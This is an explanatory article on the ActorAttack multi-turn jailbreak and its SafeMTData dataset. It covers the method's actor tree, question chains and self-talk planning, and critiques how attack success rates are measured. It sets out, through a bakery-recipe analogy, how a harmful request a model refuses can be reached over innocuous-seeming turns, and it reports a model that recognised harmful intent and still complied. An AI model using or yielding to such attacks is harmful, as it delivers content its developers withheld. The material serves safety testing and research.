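# Actor-based multi-turn jailbreaks and the SafeMTData dataset

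## Background: refusals, jailbreaks and conversations of several turns

ActorAttack is an automated method for testing the safety training of language models. It starts from a harmful request that a model refuses, and checks whether the model will produce the same content over a series of ordinary questions about related people, objects and events. Ren, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* in October 2024 and renamed it ActorBreaker in the 2025 conference version. They also used it to build SafeMTData, a set of conversations for training models to stop partway through such an exchange.

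A refusal shows how a model responds to a request with a particular wording in a particular setting. It does not show whether the model would withhold the same content if the wording or setting changed, and until 2024 most safety tests did not check this.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large sample of the web, which includes plenty of material that nobody wants a chatbot to repeat. Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two most common techniques. In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example messages with the replies they want and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. For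 a user message u and a desired reply a, the training lowers −log p(a | u), summed over all the examples. If u is a harmful request and a is a polite refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

Neither technique erases what the model learned from the web, and a little further training can undo the refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten examples, for less than $0.20, and it then answered nearly any harmful instruction.

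Most examples used to teach refusal consist of a single harmful request and a single reply. The training set in *TRACE* (2026) has 400 harmful requests, each with a preferred refusal and a rejected reply. The refusals have a median length of 14 words, and the set contains no dialogues. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each of about 5,000 harmful instructions with a refusal. The instructions come from the data used for circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. BeaverTails, a much larger public set, has 333,000 question-and-answer pairs, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026).

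The focus on single exchanges is partly a matter of convenience. A reviewer can label one request and one reply in isolation, and the benchmarks of the time required nothing more. Conversations are also harder to write in advance. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) points out that each new user message depends on the model's previous reply. A script that follows naturally from one model's answers may make no sense after another's.

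Refusals learned from single requests do not reliably carry over to conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that a small model that reads both images and text, trained with one single-turn method, had a safety score of 73.2 on single requests and 26.9 in conversations. The two tests contain different questions, so this very large gap of 46 points does not isolate the effect of conversation.

### Jailbreaks, turns and judges

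Suppose a bakery instructs its chat assistant never to reveal the recipe for its rye loaf. The *target request* is a direct request for the recipe, which the assistant refuses. A *jailbreak* is any input or conversation that gets the assistant to reveal the recipe anyway. A *turn* is one customer message and the assistant's reply.

A single-turn jailbreak makes the whole attempt in one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak spreads it over several, none of which has to look like a request for harmful content. In *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) treat this as a different kind of threat from rephrasing the same request, because no single message reveals the whole aim.

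Somebody then has to decide whether the recipe came out. That is the job of the *judge*, a person or (far more often) another language model that scores whether a reply fulfils the target request. Many papers, ActorAttack's among them, use a five-point harmfulness score that Qi and colleagues devised. Their judge, GPT-4, receives the usage policy, the request, the reply and a description of each level, and has to write out its reasoning before it gives a number. Translated to the bakery, the levels run roughly like this:

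1. The assistant declines, or steers the customer to something it may discuss.
2. It gives a warning, or some general remarks about how rye bread works.
3. It engages with the demand and offers related material without any caution, but nothing that really serves the customer's purpose.
4. It gives away protected details, such as part of the ingredient list, without delivering the full recipe.
5. It hands over the recipe as asked.

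Ren and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge and count only a score of 5 as success, so a reply that gives half of a harmful recipe is a failed attack. This threshold is demanding on paper, but its strictness in practice depends on how readily the judge gives 5s, and judges differ on that. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a reply actually breaks the rules, which is what researchers want to know, from the judge's score, which is an imperfect measure of it.

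### Attack success rate, and why the number of tries matters

The *attack success rate* is the share of target requests for which the model produced the harmful content, according to the judge. It depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed.

The same transcripts can give different attack success rates, depending on how successes are counted. For example, an attack might try each of 200 requests three times, failing every time on 80 requests and succeeding once on 60, twice on 40 and all three times on 20. If a request counts as broken when any try succeeds, the success rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. If each conversation is counted separately, 60 + 80 + 60 = 200 of the 600 succeed, or 33%. If a request counts only when every try succeeds, the rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Three tries is a realistic number, since Ren and colleagues by default build three separate conversations for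 each request.

If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at one third and K at 3, this is about 70%. The example above reaches only 60% because its successes cluster on the weaker requests, as they tend to in real data. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how repetition alone can raise an attack's success rate from 1% on a single try to about 60% over 90 tries.

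They also tested harmful requests without an attack. When they sent 50 requests once each to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, none succeeded. They then sent the same requests, word for word, 100 times each at an ordinary randomness setting, and their stricter judge found at least one success for half of them. So an attack that allows many tries gets some of its score from repetition alone, and a fair baseline would give the plain request just as many tries.

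Russinovich and colleagues tested their attack, Crescendo, on GPT-4 with ten independent runs for each of 50 requests. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs, but at least one run succeeded for 98% of the requests. Their results also show that the choice between these two measures can change how attacks rank. PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a single message to another, beat many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with made-up examples of compliance, by 40% to 37% when success was averaged over runs. It lost by 76% to 86% when one successful run was enough.

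Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attack success rates based on different numbers of tries to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. No sample size would fix that comparison. When an attack success rate is reported without the number of tries, readers can't tell whether a comparison that uses it has the same flaw.

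### HarmBench

The choice of requests also matters. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with little overlap between them. Those papers had overlooked the setting for how long a reply the model may generate, which could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench is a public set of 510 harmful requests, called behaviours, with fixed test conditions. Of these, 200 are "standard" requests that stand on their own, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Its creators worked from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and chose things that most reasonable people would not want a public model to do.

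HarmBench's set of requests became a common benchmark, and most of the results on ActorAttack use it. But papers can report an "attack success rate on HarmBench" and calculate it differently, so their rates are not always comparable. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the share of individual test inputs that succeed. Trying several conversations for each request and keeping the best one is a more generous measure.

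### Multi-turn attacks before ActorAttack

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published in April 2024, did much to interest researchers in jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. The attack escalates gradually. It opens with a general, innocent question related to the target request, and each later message asks for a little more, building on what the model has just written. They compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. With the bakery's assistant, the conversation might begin with the history of rye bread and move in small steps towards this particular loaf.

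In a side experiment, they tested how much the earlier turns contribute, using a three-question sequence whose last step asked Llama 2 70B for a paragraph containing a swear word. The model's estimated chance of complying was 99.9% with both earlier questions in place and 17.3% without the first. The final message was identical in both cases, so a filter that read only that message could not have told them apart. The experiment covered one model and one mild topic, and the estimate is based on the likely first word of the reply, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

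In May 2024, Yang, Tang and colleagues published *Chain of Attack*, which measures how close in meaning each reply is to the target request and steers the conversation so that the closeness rises from turn to turn. A model judge then gives a yes-or-no verdict. On one set of 50 requests, the method's success rates were 96% against Vicuna, 68% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28% against Llama 2. PAIR, which needs only a single turn, scored 100%, 60% and 10% on the same set, so the multi-turn method did better against GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 but not against Vicuna. In Russinovich and colleagues' own comparison, Chain of Attack reached only 22% on GPT-4. These rates apply only to the models tested, all of which are now old.

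The strongest early evidence on multi-turn jailbreaks came from a Scale AI study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, people who probe models for failures before release, to try 240 requests from HarmBench on four defended models. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window, and up to three could attempt the same request. Human reviewers checked the claimed successes, and GPT-4o filtered them again. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks against three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

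| Defence | Human red teamers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking (RR) | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| Refusal training that extends further into the reply (DERTA) | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET, a closed model with circuit breaking | 70.4% | 0.0% (from CYGNET's developers, under their own set-up) |

A defence that seemed to stop nearly all automated attacks failed in half to three quarters of cases when a person could converse with the defended model. On HarmBench, 91.6% of the successful human attempts took more than one turn.

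The study's design cannot show that conversation alone caused the gap, because the red teamers differed from the programs in several ways at once: they were human, they could send as many messages as fitted into half an hour, they could change the model's randomness setting, and a second or third person sometimes started afresh. Li and colleagues caution against a one-to-one comparison for these reasons. They suggest a future experiment that restricts people to a single turn, which would separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of several turns. The figures do show that low scores against single-turn programs were a poor guide to how well these models would resist attacks in a chat.

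Li and colleagues noted that human red teaming is orders of magnitude more expensive than running a program, and they called for automated attacks that use several turns. Their paper appeared in August 2024, two months before ActorAttack.

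## How the attack maps people and things around a refused request

Before ActorAttack starts a conversation, an attacker language model lists people and things connected with the target request. It then picks one and plans a series of questions about it that lead towards the content the tested model refuses to give.

Ten researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Beihang University created the method. *Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their paper, presented it as ActorAttack. Ren and colleagues published the renamed version in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna, but the public code kept the old name. The first version is mainly about hiding a harmful purpose across several messages, while the ACL version is about the gap between blunt harmful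 requests and ordinary questions on related subjects. The procedure is essentially the same in both.

Ren and colleagues drew on sociology to address two problems. An attacker has to hide the purpose of the conversation, and a thorough safety test has to find many different routes to the same content, because a model that blocks one may leave another open.

### Actor-network theory

Actor-network theory is an approach to studying science and technology that Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and others developed in the 1980s. Ren and colleagues cite Latour's *Science in Action* (1987), which proposes studying facts and machines while people are still making them, before anyone treats them as settled. One of Latour's rules is to treat the human and non-human resources that go into this work symmetrically. One of his principles is that the qualities of a fact or machine result from what many others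 later do with it, so nobody can understand it in isolation.

One of Latour's examples is Tom West, an engineer at the computer maker Data General, who got into a basement at night to look inside a rival company's new machine. West pulled out the circuit boards and estimated what they cost. He also thought the way the parts communicated reflected the rival's cautious, bureaucratic style. Latour counts all of this as part of West's technical judgement, and thinks a historian who separated the circuits from the office politics would misdescribe it.

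*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) applies the idea further from the laboratory. In the 1970s, scallop stocks were falling in Brittany. Three researchers had seen Japanese growers raise scallop larvae on collectors, structures in the sea that shelter the larvae from predators, and hoped to do the same in St Brieuc Bay. They needed fishermen to support the restocking and scientific colleagues to take an interest. They also needed the larvae of the local species to attach themselves to the collectors, and nobody knew whether they would.

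Callon uses the same vocabulary for all these parties and counts the scallops as actors alongside the people. Larvae that don't attach can ruin the plan, just as fishermen who lose interest can. He also shows that the researchers defined each party by its role in the plan. To them, a scallop was a creature that could anchor itself, and a fisherman was someone whose long-term income depended on the stock.

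Ren and colleagues apply two of these ideas to harmful requests. A harmful act involves objects, texts and institutions as well as people, and any of them can be the subject of a conversation. Each is also related to the act in a particular way, which guides the conversation.

### A tree with six branches

The *actor network* in ActorAttack is a tree with the target request at its root. The first layer below the root holds six types of actor: creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation and regulation. The second layer holds named actors of each type.

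Ren and colleagues sort actors into six types by how they influence the target. Distribution, for instance, covers actors that spread harmful behaviour or information. Within each type, the attacker looks for both human actors, such as historical figures and influential people, and non-human ones, such as books, media and social movements. This gives twelve categories in all.

A language model fills in the names. Ren and colleagues write this step as

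G_inst ~ p(x, G_concept; θ)

where x is the target request, G_concept is the tree with its six types but no names, and θ stands for the weights of the attacking model. G_inst is the finished tree. The sign ~ means that the model draws it at random from all the trees it might produce, with likelier ones coming up more often. In practice, somebody gives a model the request and the six headings and keeps the names it writes under them.

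Nobody has to research the subject, because the names come from a language model's own knowledge. Ren and colleagues treat the model as a "knowledge base", since its training covered vast amounts of text, which explains the phrase "self-discovered clues" in the subtitle of the 2024 version. They ran the attacking model at a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of randomness in its output, so a second run on the same request can give different names.

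Different requests lead to different trees, and the six types within each tree lead to different conversations about the same request. An attack that always started from the same sort of question would miss weaknesses that appear only when the conversation starts differently.

Because the tree comes from a model's memory, it is likely to be full and accurate for a well-known subject but may be thin or contain invented names for an obscure one. Ren and colleagues built their trees only in English. They point out that other languages come with different histories and cultures, so the same request might have different actors in, say, Arabic or Japanese.

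### The bakery's tree

The bakery with the secret rye loaf recipe shows how the tree works. Suppose that newspapers have written about the bakery, since otherwise a language model would have no names to offer. The tree might then look like this:

| Type | Relation to the recipe | Human actor | Non-human actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Brought the recipe into being | The founder | The founder's notebook |
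| Execution | Carries it out | The baker | The oven |
| Distribution | Passes the loaf on to others | The delivery driver | The shop |
| Reception | Receives the loaf | The customers | A restaurant's menu |
| Facilitation | Supplies what the work needs | The miller | The mill |
| Regulation | Sets or checks the limits | The food inspector | The labelling rules |

Ren and colleagues keep each actor together with its link to the target, and the attacker uses the pair as its starting point. The attacker needs the link because "the mill" alone could lead a conversation anywhere, while "the mill that grinds the flour for this loaf" leads towards the ingredients.

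Each of the six types is connected to the recipe in a different way. The founder devised it, so a conversation about the founder's training can lead to the breads that inspired the loaf. The baker follows it every morning, and a description of the baker's day would include times and temperatures. The shop has to describe the loaf to sell it. Customers know the taste and texture, from which a keen home baker could work out a good deal of the recipe. The mill supplies the flour, and the type of flour is part of the recipe.

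The food inspector has no part in making the bread, but keeping the bakery within limits requires knowing which allergens a loaf contains and how the bakery stores its dough. People who control an activity often know it in detail, and the texts they write often include that detail. A conversation about the rules for a product can therefore easily move on to the product itself. Regulation is one of the types that Ren and colleagues illustrate in their appendix, with conversations that they shortened to leave out some of the harmful detail.

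The types overlap. In a small bakery the founder may also be the baker, and a restaurant that serves the loaf both receives it and passes it on. This overlap doesn't hinder the attack, because the attacker just needs a wide range of starting points. The six types also leave gaps. A rival who has spent years trying to copy the loaf would know a lot about the recipe but doesn't clearly fit any of them.

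A customer could reasonably ask about any actor in the table. The bakery would want its assistant to discuss the founder and answer questions about allergens, so it could not protect the recipe by banning these subjects.

### From an actor to a conversation

After picking an actor, the attacker plans a *question chain*, a sequence of topics leading from the actor to the target request. It chooses each topic based on the target request, the actor and the topics already in the chain. A chain that starts from the mill might go from the kinds of rye it grinds, to what local bakers make with each, to this particular loaf.

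The attacking model then writes the questions before it contacts the model under test. After each question, it writes the reply it expects and bases the next question on that reply. Ren and colleagues call this "self-talk" and use it to address the difficulty of writing conversations in advance, which Russinovich and colleagues had noted. Ren and colleagues suppose that language models give similar replies to the same question because their developers train them on similar data. If so, a conversation drafted with predicted replies should work on several models without changes.

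The bakery comparison is less exact here. The bakery's assistant knows the recipe only because the bakery put it in the instructions, so an outside model could not predict that part of the conversation. But much of the general knowledge about a harmful subject is likely to be in both models' training data.

Predictions can still be wrong, so the attacker may adapt the questions during the real conversation. A judge model evaluates each reply. If the tested model has no information about the actor, the attacker starts again with another actor. If the tested model refuses, the attacker can revise and retry the question a limited number of times. A conversation has at most five questions by default, and the attack stops as soon as one conversation receives the top harmfulness score.

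Ren and colleagues also ran the attack without adapting the questions to the tested model's replies. This test shows how well a fixed script of ordinary-looking questions works.

### What the theory adds to a checklist

The six types come from Ren and colleagues, not from actor-network theory, whose founders had reservations about lists of this kind. In *Science in Action*, Latour tells researchers to list everyone and everything that does the work, "no matter how long and heterogeneous" the list becomes. Callon objects to imposing "a pre-established grid of analysis" on the people and things under study. He wants the researcher to follow them and find out how they define and connect the parts of their world. Latour (1998), in *On Actor Network Theory*, describes the approach as a "completely empty frame", a description that does not fit a frame with six preset headings.

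Drawing a network doesn't by itself make a study an application of actor-network theory. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) imagines a conversation between a professor and a doctoral student who wants to apply the theory to a company. The student has traced connections between computer chips, money, countries and boardrooms, and thinks that doing so applies the theory. The professor replies that any social theory could have shown that these things form a network. He describes actor-network theory as a mostly negative method for keeping researchers from sorting what they find into separate categories too early.

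ActorAttack's tree sorts actors into types at the start. It also lacks the connections between actors that interested Callon most. Each actor is linked to the target request through its type, but the founder is not linked to the mill, or the inspector to the baker. In the scallop study, the parties define one another and those definitions can fail as events unfold, whereas the tree's links are fixed descriptions that a model writes all at once.

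Latour (1998) complains in *On Recalling ANT* that every part of the name "actor-network theory" is misleading, including the hyphen. He explains that "network" originally meant a series of transformations, but after the web arrived, people took it to mean information that travels instantly and unchanged.

These objections would matter in a work of sociology, but a method for testing language models can borrow an idea loosely and still find real weaknesses. The theory is useful here if it led Ren and colleagues to actors that a plainer instruction would have missed, and it may have. Someone listing the people connected with a loaf will probably think of the baker and the customers, and may forget the labelling rules or the founder's notebook. Treating human and non-human actors alike corrects for that habit. Including facilitation and regulation also brings in actors that someone thinking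 only of makers and buyers might overlook.

But an instruction to name related people, objects, texts and organisations would correct for the same habit without reference to Latour. Later attacks use other schemes. *HarmNet* (2025) builds a similar network with headings such as tools, techniques and regulations. MUSE-A, an attack that *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) includes in its comparisons, uses frame semantics, a linguistic theory in which a word brings to mind a whole scene with its usual roles. "Sell", for example, suggests a buyer, a seller, goods and a price. These roles would also give an attacker a list of related people and things.

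An experiment could separate the effect of the theory from the effect of having a checklist. It would keep the attacking model, the number of actors and the number of questions the same, and change only the instruction for finding actors. One version would use the six types, another would ask for related people and things, and a third would use six headings from some other source. Success rates by actor type can't separate the two effects, since all the types come from the same list. The comparison with Crescendo can't either, because the two attacks also plan their conversations differently.

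The planning may matter a good deal, since a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li and colleagues found evidence that success depends more on how deliberately an attacker organises the turns around a purpose than on a longer context or more queries. On the evidence so far, it's safest to treat actor-network theory as the inspiration for a useful checklist, whose six headings would work just as well for an attacker who had never heard of Latour.

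### The contrast with Crescendo

Ren and colleagues regard Crescendo as the closest earlier method to their own. The main difference is where the conversations start. In Crescendo's automated version, the attacking model imitates a fixed set of examples written by people, while ActorAttack has the model produce a new set of starting points for each request.

Ren and colleagues argue that Crescendo works less well when a request is unlike its examples, and that repeated runs tend to resemble the examples and one another. They illustrate this with three independent runs of Crescendo on a single request, which all opened with questions about much the same everyday subject. The developers of a competing attack chose this one case, so it is weak evidence by itself. They make a similar complaint about Chain of Attack, which takes its seed examples from PAIR.

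In the bakery case, a Crescendo attacker whose examples all begin with a question about history might start every conversation by asking about the history of rye bread. ActorAttack could start one conversation by asking about the mill and the next by asking about the food inspector.

ActorAttack still uses some human input, since Ren and colleagues wrote the six headings. But a heading such as "distribution" fits almost any request, unlike an example conversation, which has a particular subject.

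Crescendo builds each message on the reply it has just received, so its questions fit the conversation, but without an overall plan they can drift away from the target. Ren and colleagues found such drift in the Crescendo conversations they examined. ActorAttack plans its whole sequence of questions first, which keeps them related to the target, but they may not fit the tested model's actual replies. Adapting the questions during the conversation reduces that problem and makes the two methods more alike.

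Some later comparisons use very little of the tree. *Not All Turns Matter* compared ActorAttack, limited to one actor per request and with adaptation switched on, to a version of Crescendo that allowed up to five turns and one backtrack. With a single actor, the six types affect only where the one conversation starts, so the test measures little of the variety the tree is meant to provide.

Ren and colleagues also distinguish their method from attacks that break a harmful request into smaller, less harmful questions. They think developers could counter those attacks fairly easily by adding the smaller questions to the safety training. Questions about an actor are harder to counter this way, because many are not parts of the harmful request. A bakery could train its assistant to refuse questions about the loaf's proving time, but if the assistant also refused questions about the founder, the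 mill and the allergens, it would be of little use to customers.

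## What the original experiments measured

Ren and colleagues tested ActorAttack on six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Meta's Llama 3 in its 8B and 70B sizes. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the success rates are now of historical interest. The smaller experiments, which vary one part of the attack at a time, remain more useful because they provide evidence about why the attack worked.

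### The set-up

The target requests came from HarmBench, and the attack ran at its default limits of three conversations per request and five questions per conversation. GPT-4o wrote the questions and judged the replies, and in one of the six tests it was also the model under attack.

The attacking model ran at a temperature of 1 and the tested models at 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word and so gives nearly the same reply to the same question. A second conversation in ActorAttack therefore helps mainly because the attacker asks about something else, whereas Nguyen and colleagues sent identical requests repeatedly and got their extra successes from randomness in the tested model's replies.

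The paper doesn't state how many requests the main test used, but it was probably 200. ActorAttack's rates in that test are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 requests, and HarmBench has exactly 200 "standard" requests. With 200 requests, a rate near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

According to the first version of the paper, some of the smaller experiments used only 50 requests, drawn evenly across HarmBench's categories and checked by hand for near-duplicates. At that size, each request counts for two percentage points, and the margin of error is 11 to 14 points for rates between 50% and 80%. The experiments on conversation length and adaptation probably used the larger set, because their results include half points, which 50 requests cannot produce.

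### Success rates on the six models

In the conference version, ActorAttack succeeded on an average of 77.7% of requests across the six models. Crescendo averaged 49.3% and Chain of Attack 19.3%. The first version's main table covered five models and compared ActorAttack only with single-turn attacks, of which CodeAttack did best.

| Model | CodeAttack | ActorAttack, 2024 version | ActorAttack, 2025 version | 2025 version, without adaptation |
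|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 66.5% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 75.0% |
| Average of these five | 57.8% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 72.7% |
| o1-preview | – | – | 60.0% | – |

The lowest attack success rate in the 2025 version was 60%, on o1-preview, an early model that reasons in writing before it answers. In one published example, o1-preview identified the harmful purpose and then complied.

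CodeAttack presents a request as a programming task. Ren had also led the team that created it, so it is unlikely to have been set up carelessly. Ren and colleagues point out that it relies on a handwritten template containing malicious instructions that a developer could learn to recognise. The other four single-turn attacks did much worse, with average success rates between 12.5% and 27.5%. They include PAIR and GCG, which automatically searches for text that weakens a model's refusals. Two of their rates, 55.8% for GCG on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.7% for PAIR on Llama 3 8B, are impossible with 200 requests counted once each, so at least some of the baselines must use a different number of test cases or a different way of counting.

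The comparison with Crescendo matters more, since both attacks use conversations. A 28-point gap is too large to put down to chance if both attacks faced the same 200 requests, but the main worry is that they may have had different numbers of attempts. ActorAttack had three conversations per request, which is why *SEMA* (2026) reads its rate as success within three attempts. The appendix gives settings for the single-turn attacks but not for Crescendo or Chain of Attack, so a reader cannot tell how many fresh starts those two had. Crescendo's 49.3% is nearer to the 56.2% its developers reported for single runs than to their 98% for the best of ten. That would fit a test that allowed Crescendo few restarts, although the models and requests were different.

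Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing how two attacks scored on a particular set of transcripts and inferring that one is the better attack. The inference extends to requests and conditions beyond the test, and a higher score supports it only if both scores measure the same thing. ActorAttack scored higher than Crescendo in the original experiments, but concluding that it is the better attack requires a test with matched budgets. *MT-JailBench* (2026) later ran such a test, and ActorAttack lost a substantial part of its success rate.

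### The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

ActorAttack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 66.5% to 78.5% between the two versions, and its rate without adaptation rose from 54.5% to 65.5%. The figures for the other four models were identical in both versions.

A 12-point change would be 24 requests out of 200, which is more than sampling error would normally produce. A new run, a different release of the model or a corrected mistake could explain it. In the first version, Claude was clearly the most resistant of the five models, 12 points below the next lowest, but in the second it ties with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the year before.

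The older figure also seems to have stayed in use. *HarmNet*, which appeared three months after the conference version, reports 68.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.1 points above the next best attack. The next best attack therefore scored 66.5%, exactly ActorAttack's rate in the first version. If the comparison did use that older rate, the revised figure would put HarmNet about ten points behind ActorAttack on this model instead of slightly ahead.

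The conference version also has smaller inconsistencies. The text gives averages of 45.0% for Crescendo and 18.3% for Chain of Attack, but the table gives 49.3% and 19.3%. The figure for Llama 3 8B is 79.0% in the main results and 78.0% in the comparison of defences, where it is the undefended model. These discrepancies don't change the order of the attacks, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

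### Questions written in advance

Ren and colleagues switched off the adaptation step to test how well the attacker's prepared questions worked unchanged. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 81.2% to 72.7%.

The fixed questions therefore kept about nine tenths of the attack's success, although the attacker had written them without seeing any replies from the model under test. This is good evidence for the method's premise that models trained on similar data give similar answers and share weaknesses. It also means that someone could write a set of conversations once and use it on many models, and that blocking one attacker's account would not remove the script.

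Adaptation helped the attack much more against some models than others. It added 4 points on each of the two OpenAI models in this test, 10.5 to 11 on the Llama models and 13 on Claude. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the predicted replies. It should predict its own answers well, and those of another OpenAI model fairly well, which leaves less for adaptation to correct. A test with a Llama or Claude model as the attacker would show whether the pattern depends on the attacker, but the published experiments all use GPT-4o.

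The 8.5-point average gain also combines the effect of questions that fit the conversation better with that of extra chances from retrying a question or switching to another actor.

### Longer conversations

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues changed the maximum number of turns in each conversation from two to five.

| Model | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
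| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.5% | 53.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.0% | 79.0% | 84.5% | 85.5% |

Every model produced harmful content more often when the attacker had more turns. Both Llama models did so for at least two thirds of the requests within two turns. The fifth turn added only one or two percentage points for them, but about 14 for GPT-4o and Claude. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude were still rising steeply when the experiment stopped, so the results under the default five-turn limit probably understate how often longer conversations would have succeeded against them.

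On GPT-4o, ActorAttack fell just short of CodeAttack's 70.5% with four turns and passed it only with five, so a short conversation is not always stronger than a single message. ActorAttack's largest lead over CodeAttack was on Llama 3 8B with two turns (67% against 46%) and on Claude with five (78.5% against 39.5%).

Ren and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of moves open to the attacker. A longer conversation lets the attacker approach the subject in smaller steps, and it gives the model more of its own earlier text to build on. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It also has no one-turn condition, in which the attacker would ask only its most pointed question about the actor. Such a condition would have shown how much of the effect comes from the choice of subject and how much from the turns leading up to that question.

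### Success by type of actor

Two experiments test the tree of six actor types, the most distinctive part of the method. In the first, the attacker used three actors of a single type for each request. All six types worked fairly well on both open and closed models. Creation, for instance, succeeded on 44% of requests with GPT-4o and 54% with Llama 3 70B. Regulation had the lowest success rate.

The ranking of the types is too uncertain to base a defence on. If this experiment used the sample of 50, two rates near 45% would have to differ by almost 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less because the same requests were used for every type. Regulation could plausibly come last because a conversation about rules tends to produce more rules and starts further from the activity itself.

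In the second experiment, Ren and colleagues combined the types, starting with creation and adding the others one by one. They counted a request as a successful jailbreak if any type used so far had worked.

| Types combined | Conversations allowed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 3 | 54% | 44% | 46% | 54% |
| + execution | 6 | 66% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
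| + distribution | 9 | 74% | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| + reception | 12 | 78% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| + facilitation | 15 | 80% | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| + regulation | 18 | 84% | 80% | 86% | 90% |

The percentages are based on 50 requests, so GPT-4o's rise from 44% to 80% is a rise from 22 requests to 40. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 31% to 58% for the first figure and 67% to 89% for the second.

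Ren and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the types expose different weaknesses, "proving the necessity of our categorization". A simple calculation gives a more limited picture. Suppose the types failed independently, so that a request which had survived creation was no more likely than any other to survive execution. The chance that at least one type succeeds would then be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)(1 − p₆)

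where each p is the success rate of one type on its own. GPT-4o's six rates combine to about 97%. As a check on the size of that number, six types that each succeeded 44% of the time, as creation did, would give 1 − 0.56⁶, or 96.9%.

The observed figure was 80%, so no type succeeded on ten of the 50 requests. If the types had failed independently, only one or two requests would have been left unbroken. The difference is far too big for sampling error. The types mostly succeeded on the same easier requests.

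Execution broke 7 of the 28 requests that creation had missed, distribution 5 of the remaining 21, reception 3 of 16, facilitation 2 of 13 and regulation 1 of 11. The share falls from a quarter to a tenth as the easier requests run out. A very crude model reproduces the curve quite well. It assumes that a fifth of the requests never break and that each type succeeds on 55% of the breakable requests that remain, which gives totals of 44%, 64%, 73%, 77%, 79% and 79%. A smooth range from easy to hard requests would also fit, in which case a more patient attacker might have broken the last ten.

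The attack may have failed on a request because GPT-4o's safety training covered it well, because the model didn't know the answer, or because the attacker found no useful actors. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

Regulation was tried last, so it was credited only with successes on requests that the other five types had all missed. It added four successes across the four models, with two on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one each on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and none on Llama 3 8B. A different order would have divided the successes differently among the types without changing the final totals. These results provide little evidence that all six types are needed.

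### Variety or more tries

Each added actor type also adds three conversations, so the attacker's tries increase from 3 to 18 down the table. The success rate could rise because the new actors are of a different kind or because there are more of them. Because the experiment changes both at once, it cannot separate the two explanations.

Ren and colleagues did not compare eighteen actors of one type with three actors of each of the six types. If the mixed group did better, variety would explain the difference. They did vary the number of actors in a separate experiment, keeping the best score that any actor achieved, and found that more actors led to more scores of 5. But adding another score can never lower the best one, so an increase is expected.

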